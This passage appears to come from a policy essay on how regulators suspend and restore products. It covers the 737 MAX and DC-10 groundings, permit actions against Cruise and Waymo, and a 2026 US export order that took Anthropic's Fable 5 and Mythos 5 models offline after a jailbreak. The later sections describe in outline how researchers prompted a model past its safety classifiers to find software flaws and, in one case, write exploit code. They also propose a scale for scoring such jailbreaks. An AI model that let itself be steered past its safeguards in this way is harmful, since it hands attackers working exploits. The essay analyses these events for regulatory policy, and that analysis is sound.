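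Private settlements are another risk. A quarter of the patent petitions that ended in the year to September 2025 did so because the parties settled. If a developer could pay a researcher to drop a petition, the agency might never learn whether the model was dangerous, so the agency should keep the case open even if the two sides settle.

The agency could also run the same test on similar models, including the petitioner's own. A developer would then have less to gain from reporting a rival's fault as unique when it knew the fault was common across the industry, and the agency would learn which other approvals it needed to reopen.

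## The Boeing 737 MAX and driverless cars: suspension followed by conditional return

Transport regulators often stop a product within days of an accident and let it return once the maker has fixed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing's 737 MAX, which it grounded in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has taken similar action against driverless cars. Because AI software drives those cars, the DMV's decisions are among the few examples of a regulator restricting an AI system already in public use.

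### Approving the design, the aircraft and the airline

An airliner needs several permissions before it can carry passengers. The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in safe condition to fly. The airline needs a certificate too. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding rule requiring owners to make specified inspections or repairs by a deadline.

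Federal law lets the FAA modify, suspend or revoke any of these certificates, "in whole or in part", when safety and the public interest require it. A separate provision lets the agency issue orders that take effect immediately in an emergency. The FAA used the emergency provision for the 737 MAX and left the certificates alone:

| Permission | What it covers | During the 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|
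| Type certificate | The design | Boeing kept it |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | Owners kept theirs but could not carry passengers |
| Air carrier certificate | An airline's operations | Airlines kept theirs and flew other aircraft |

The FAA therefore did not have to decide at the outset whether the whole design was defective.

### The first 737 MAX crash and the FAA's risk estimate

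On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Within days, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of fault.

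In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing had reason to doubt this, because in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken about ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about this. Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

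The predicted risk was alarming over 30 years but looked small over a few months. Boeing had delivered only 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. Spreading the predicted crashes evenly over aircraft and years gives roughly a 1% chance of another crash in the three months after the estimate. If one pilot in ten was likely to fail, the chance was closer to 10%. An official who trusted the 1% figure might well have thought there was time to wait for new software.

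The committee could not determine which FAA leaders had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told committee staff he did not know its details. When they suggested that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, he replied, "Yes, we did." A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a named senior official to approve continued use whenever its staff predict deaths above a set level.

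### How other countries acted first

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, followed with an emergency directive on the evening of 12 March (*Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). The FAA kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe until it grounded it on 13 March, after dozens of countries had already acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

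The FAA attributed its change of mind to new evidence. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited wreckage from the Ethiopian crash and improved satellite tracking of the flight. This evidence showed "some similarities" to the Lion Air crash and raised the possibility of a shared cause, though the agency did not need to prove what that cause was to issue the order.

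It is hard to tell how much the foreign groundings influenced the FAA, because the new data arrived at the same time. The groundings protected passengers in other countries while the FAA waited, and made it harder for the agency to treat the Lion Air crash as a "one-off", as its officials had described it to two committee leaders in February.

### The conditions for the 737 MAX's return

The emergency order allowed aircraft already in the air to land. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to a storage or repair base. Boeing could get experimental certificates, which it needed to test design changes and show in flight that its repair worked.

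The order had no end date. It said only that the FAA would lift the ban once it was no longer needed to address the emergency. The agency worked out detailed conditions over the following months and published them in August 2020 as a draft directive for public comment.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it used two sensors and could not activate repeatedly. It also fixed an alert meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed. Pilots had to complete new training, and Boeing now recommended simulator sessions after trying for years to avoid a requirement for them. The House committee thought that this earlier effort had kept some safety improvements out of the design.

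The FAA approved the amended design on 17 November 2020 and began lifting the ban the next day, 20 months after imposing it. Its notice, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), set different conditions for three groups of aircraft. Newly certified aircraft could fly at once because they had to match the amended design. Existing US aircraft had to wait two days for the final directive to take effect, and each needed the repairs before its next flight. Foreign aircraft could enter US airspace at once, but the FAA warned that it would act against any whose home authority did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative.

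Other regulators made their own decisions instead of simply accepting the FAA's. Canada and the European Union finished their own reviews in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft only in January 2023.

### The DC-10: suspending the design certificate

In 1979 the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate itself. An American Airlines DC-10 had lost an engine while taking off from Chicago on 25 May and crashed, killing 273 people. The official accident report, republished by the FAA (2022), shows that the agency first told airlines, on 28 May, to inspect the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, for cracks. It widened the inspections the next day and again on 4 June.

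The FAA at first grounded only those DC-10s whose engine and pylon had been removed together with a forklift, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Some airlines had used this procedure although the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine and pylon one at a time. A passengers' association asked a court to order a complete grounding, which the FAA initially opposed, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

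Inspectors kept finding cracks, and an audit suggested that the pylon might never have met the certification rules. On 6 June the FAA suspended the type certificate. McDonnell Douglas called the order "extreme and unwarranted" because the defects had appeared only on the earliest version of the DC-10, but Time noted that all three versions had almost identical pylons. A regulator that suspends an AI model will also have to decide whether to suspend related models, and the components they share are a better guide to that decision than their product names.

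The DC-10 order set a clearer legal test for return to service than the 737 MAX order did. The DC-10 suspension would last until the FAA found that the aircraft met the certification rules, whereas the 737 MAX ban would last until the FAA judged the emergency over. A manufacturer can prepare evidence more easily for the DC-10 test, but the 737 MAX test gives the regulator more room to add requirements as it learns what went wrong.

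Suspending the certificate also gave the airlines a quick way to appeal. In July, Judge William Fowler of the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA certificate actions, ruled that the suspension should end in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed to the full board. An FAA lawyer said the agency would appeal and the aircraft would remain grounded anyway, because a separate order barred DC-10s from taking off or landing in the United States (Bloxham (1979), in *Blow to DC10 hopes*).

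The FAA let the DC-10 fly again on 13 July, after 37 days, with new inspection rules. Mechanics had to check the pylons for cracks before the next flight, repeat some of the checks every 100 flying hours and report the results within 24 hours. The rules also covered the dangerous practice of installing the engine and pylon as one unit. Any aircraft on which mechanics did this would count as unfit to fly.

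#### Limits on banning foreign aircraft

The FAA had also kept foreign DC-10s out of US airspace, and several European airlines sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Bond* (Robb, 1981), more than two years after the ban had ended. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban* (1981), an international convention let a country close its airspace because of dangerous conditions on the ground, but not because it doubted the airworthiness of particular foreign aircraft.

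The FAA's 2019 order again covered foreign aircraft. By then most other countries had grounded the 737 MAX, so foreign airlines had little reason to sue. If the FAA had acted first, a legal challenge would have been more likely.

### Cruise: a suspension for danger and for misleading the regulator

California requires separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one and offering it to the public. On 30 September 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave public deployment permits to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The permits let the companies charge for their services, but they also needed authorisation from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers (California DMV, 2021).

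On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her as well and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

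The second reason was the DMV's claim that, at a meeting on 3 October, Cruise showed it video of the collision that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the dragging. DMV officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video at the meeting.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video for several groups of officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but never pointed it out, because they planned to rely on the video to show it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

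Even on that account, Cruise failed to tell the DMV the most important fact about the accident. The DMV depends on companies for such information because they hold the recordings and software logs. A regulator that cannot trust a company's report of one accident has reason to doubt its reports of others, so misleading the regulator should be a separate ground for suspension.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also agreed that year to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless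 cars in California.

Cruise was already losing billions of dollars, so the suspension was probably not the only cause of its collapse. But a temporary order can end a company that depends on one product, and regulators should not assume a suspension is mild just because the permit has not been revoked.

#### A duty to volunteer information

Boeing and Cruise both had information that their regulators needed, and both denied withholding it improperly. An AI law could prevent much of this dispute by stating what a developer must disclose without being asked. After a serious incident, the developer might have to preserve the logs and, within three days, send a written account of everything it knew, including what the model did after the first harm occurred. The regulator could then check the account against the logs instead of working out who saw what during a video call.

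The law should also treat honest mistakes differently from concealment. Penalizing a developer for a reporting error it promptly corrects would discourage future corrections. But if a developer knowingly left a dangerous capability out of its report, the regulator could suspend the approval even while the danger was still in dispute.

### Waymo: restricting one type of road

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. It recalled about 4,000 vehicles over 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Under US vehicle law, a recall can be a software update delivered remotely.

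Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July 2026, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

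On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits to bar it from every freeway in the state. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the "recurring incursions" posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" where construction crews were working. Restrictions and repairs made after the incidents in May had not solved the problem. Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

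Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority outside California, but the same software runs in every city, so a fault in it is hard to treat as a local problem.

#### What Waymo's safety record shows

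Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. The second figure comes from its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). The company also pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

Those figures are a good argument against suspending the whole service. If they are roughly right, moving passengers from Waymos to cars with human drivers would cause more injuries than it prevented. The figures are much weaker evidence about freeway construction zones. Most of the miles must have been on city streets, because public freeway service had run for only about six months before the pause in May. A car with an excellent average record can still handle one rare situation badly, and construction workers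 on foot have little protection if it does.

The partial restriction was therefore a sensible response. Some riders have longer journeys, but the city service keeps running. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel and collect the evidence it needs to show that the fault is gone.

#### What Waymo must prove

Before freeway service resumes, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will review the evidence and decide whether service can resume, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This is stricter than relying on a company's assurance that it has updated its software. However, the published conditions do not specify how many construction zones the cars must pass through, or how often they may fail.

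The number matters because rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a Waymo would enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed zones. If each test were independent and representative, the cars would need to avoid about 3,000 closed zones in a row. Simulations could provide many of these tests, but the DMV would have to check that the simulated closures resembled real ones, which can have missing cones and badly placed signs.

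Waymo issued further recalls in November over cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported two recalls, one of which had no fix yet. The DMV gave no timeline for deciding on a return, and its restriction appears to have still been in force in early December.

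California regulations announced in April 2026 also allow restrictions that last only as long as an emergency. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. A company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News.

### Using these tools on AI models

Aviation has already influenced proposals for AI regulation, including one from Anthropic. Aviation's separate permissions could be useful for AI if a law required separate approval for a model, each version of it and each company's service built on it. The regulator could then stop a new version that had a dangerous fault and let users return to the previous one. If one company connected a sound model to a power station without adequate safeguards, the regulator could stop that service without stopping anyone else's.

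Restrictions on a model will work better when they depend on something the developer can observe and control. A car's map shows which roads are freeways, but a question about a software flaw may not show whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Suppose an approved model, working as an agent, breaks into other companies' computers during routine tasks. The regulator could bar the developer from giving the model access to outside networks and still allow ordinary chat. A ban on "harmful cyber use" would require the developer to guess each user's intentions.

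Before a suspended model can return, the regulator should state in writing which fault the developer has to fix, what test result would be good enough and who will run the test. It should keep some test questions secret, because a developer can train a model to pass known questions without removing the underlying fault. The regulator should also test the repaired model for new problems. For example, a filter that blocks attack code might also block defensive work, or fail when someone makes the same request in another language.

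A regulator should replace a partial restriction with a full suspension if the restriction doesn't work. The FAA took nine days to move from inspecting DC-10s to grounding all of them, as more cracks turned up. An AI regulator could write that step into its first order, for example by stating that it would suspend the agent altogether after a second break-in. The developer would then know in advance what would trigger a suspension, and would still be entitled to a prompt hearing after one.

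Foreign regulators could act as a check on a slow home regulator, as they did with the 737 MAX. If an American agency hesitated over a dangerous hosted model, other countries could order the developer to stop serving their residents, but they would need evidence. Aviation has international rules for investigating accidents, and investigators from several countries worked on the two 737 MAX crashes. AI regulators have no equally established system for sharing incident logs, so countries would have to agree on one in advance or rely on researchers to reproduce the fault.

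When a major foreign authority suspends a model on safety grounds, a law could require the home regulator to explain publicly within a few days either why it is taking similar action or why it thinks the model can safely stay in use. The regulator need not copy every foreign suspension, since another government might act for commercial or political reasons. In March 2019, such a rule would have required the FAA to publish its reasons for keeping the 737 MAX in the air, and the FAA would have found it difficult to leave out its own December estimate.

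## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a US order that took two models offline

The FAA can ground an aircraft under a law written for that purpose, but no US agency has a similar power over AI models. When officials decided in June 2026 that a model already on sale was too dangerous, the Commerce Department used export controls. Its order to Anthropic took two models offline worldwide for 18 days.

### The executive order of 2 June

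Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, in which he called for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

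The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. It gave agencies 60 days to design the review, so the review did not yet exist when Anthropic released its next models a week later.

### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to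 Fable 5* (2026).

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without an individual licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

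The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including people on student visas and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. An internet address may show which country a user is in, but not their citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

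On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
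|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because the government could vet each organisation that used it.

### Is using a model an export?

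Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick had no approval to revoke, but requiring a licence that the company had not needed that morning had the same effect as a suspension.

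He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a ban that included Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

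It is also doubtful that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software fell outside its rules.

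In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government had two plausible replies. One was based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, access to the model begins to resemble a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay's counterargument is that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

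Rozenshtein suggested the other reply, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To justify banning all of them, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones.

Commerce had a stronger case for cutting off foreign employees who had access to the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein warned, however, that doing so could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

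A developer has few procedural protections against an order like this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the APA, including section 558(c) and the usual rules on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. The letter did not go through the interagency review that licence applications receive. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no such review was required.

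### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

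Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

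Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers, who could use another model to do what the researchers had done. The result doesn't rule out that the technique could get something more dangerous out of Fable 5. An official who had just seen the safeguards fail might reasonably have worried about what else would get through, though the government has not published evidence that anything did.

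Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, is responsible for them. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, the order is hard to explain. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because White House officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

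The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the order's terms still allowed Americans access. The Amazon report doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5 either, since that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and was already limited to trusted partners.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

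A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model, and a hundred similar requests from one account might be noticed.

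The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. Users had complained about this before the order. Anthropic has not said how many more false alarms the new classifier causes, so it is hard to judge whether the extra protection was worth it, especially if weaker models can do the same work.

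### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
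| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for capability gain. Its breadth is harder to settle because Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while Fox's account was that testers unlocked everything Mythos could do, which would earn a very high score. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run next.

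The capability score depends on what else is available. As other models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. A relative score makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether to withdraw a single model, since attackers could switch to another one. It would be a poor guide to whether the whole industry has become too dangerous.

Anthropic promised to start work on countermeasures immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers were using against power grids or banks. The proposal does not specify a score at which a government should suspend a model. Regulators would have to choose that score themselves, preferably before the next report arrives.

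### The terms of the return

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement was more specific. The company offered officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

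Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public.

Anthropic therefore ended the dispute with something close to a conditional approval, though it had released the models without one. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

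### Emergency, licensing or retaliation

The order can reasonably be defended as an emergency measure. Officials believed that a newly released model could help people attack computer systems, and they say they asked Anthropic to act before forcing it to. Both models were hosted, so a mistake could be reversed. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which fiercely criticises the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

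But an emergency does not excuse issuing an order without reasons. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it cited the wreckage and the satellite data in its order. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic the technical evidence with the letter, even if he had to keep it from the public. Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence.

Critics from across the political spectrum saw the order as the start of a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing, because the government had acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic warned that no frontier developer could release anything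 new if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model. That is probably right, since the company believes no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

Kessler's testimony supports this view. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward for a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not come forward.

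Other critics suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain-risk label. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Lutnick also addressed his final letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer instead of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had often criticised. Some observers partly blamed Amodei. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had brought on the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

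Retaliation seems less likely to have been the main motive than it did on 12 June. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little reason to want it punished. Within two weeks, the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic soon afterwards. Hostility may still have made officials quicker to act and less willing to listen. There is no published standard against which to judge Anthropic's treatment, so the suspicion that hostility played a part is almost impossible to disprove.

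The licensing interpretation has the best support because it also explains what happened to OpenAI. It could be true even if there was a real emergency on 12 June. Once officials had found that they could stop a model with a letter, they had less need to ask Congress for a formal power.

### What customers lost

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when it went offline. One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built the model into its platform during the three days it was available. On 23 June it sued the government, saying that the order exceeded the export statutes and had taken away its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reported that Legion said each day without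 the model was eroding its ability to survive.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful. The suspension ended before anyone ruled on it, as could have happened to Barchi, the racehorse trainer. If Commerce sends another letter, a developer will have to argue the export question from the beginning.

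Customers had only three days to come to depend on the models, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. The same order would do much more damage if hospitals and banks had used the models for a year. Many contracts did not cover the shutdown. Spencer Fane explains that 18 days was longer than the short outages for which suppliers typically offer credits, but shorter than the long absences that might let a customer end the contract. It advises customers to negotiate specific terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including help with moving to another model.

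Allied governments lost access too, and some had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order may therefore have left some of the allied networks it was meant to protect more exposed for a time. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The order also gave allied governments a reason to buy from suppliers outside the reach of US law.

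### Reviews after the order

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it, and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

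The restriction delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, but customers had not yet built anything on the model. Restricting a model before release disrupts far less than restricting it afterwards, but the decision relies on tests done before millions of people have tried to break the model.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the government take part.

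The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. The government therefore reviews only models it could later order offline, even though open models can't be recalled once they are released. The exemption is less urgent because the best open models were months behind the best closed ones, but an open model that crossed the same threshold would be a much harder problem than Fable 5.

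Smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules. Even the list of trusted partners was secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Center for American Progress said officials could abuse this secrecy, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

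Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, and detailed results might help attackers. But the government could publish the threshold, the deadlines and the reasons for holding a model back without revealing the questions.

On 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four main goals of their nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

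## The EU AI Act: removing a model that needed no prior approval

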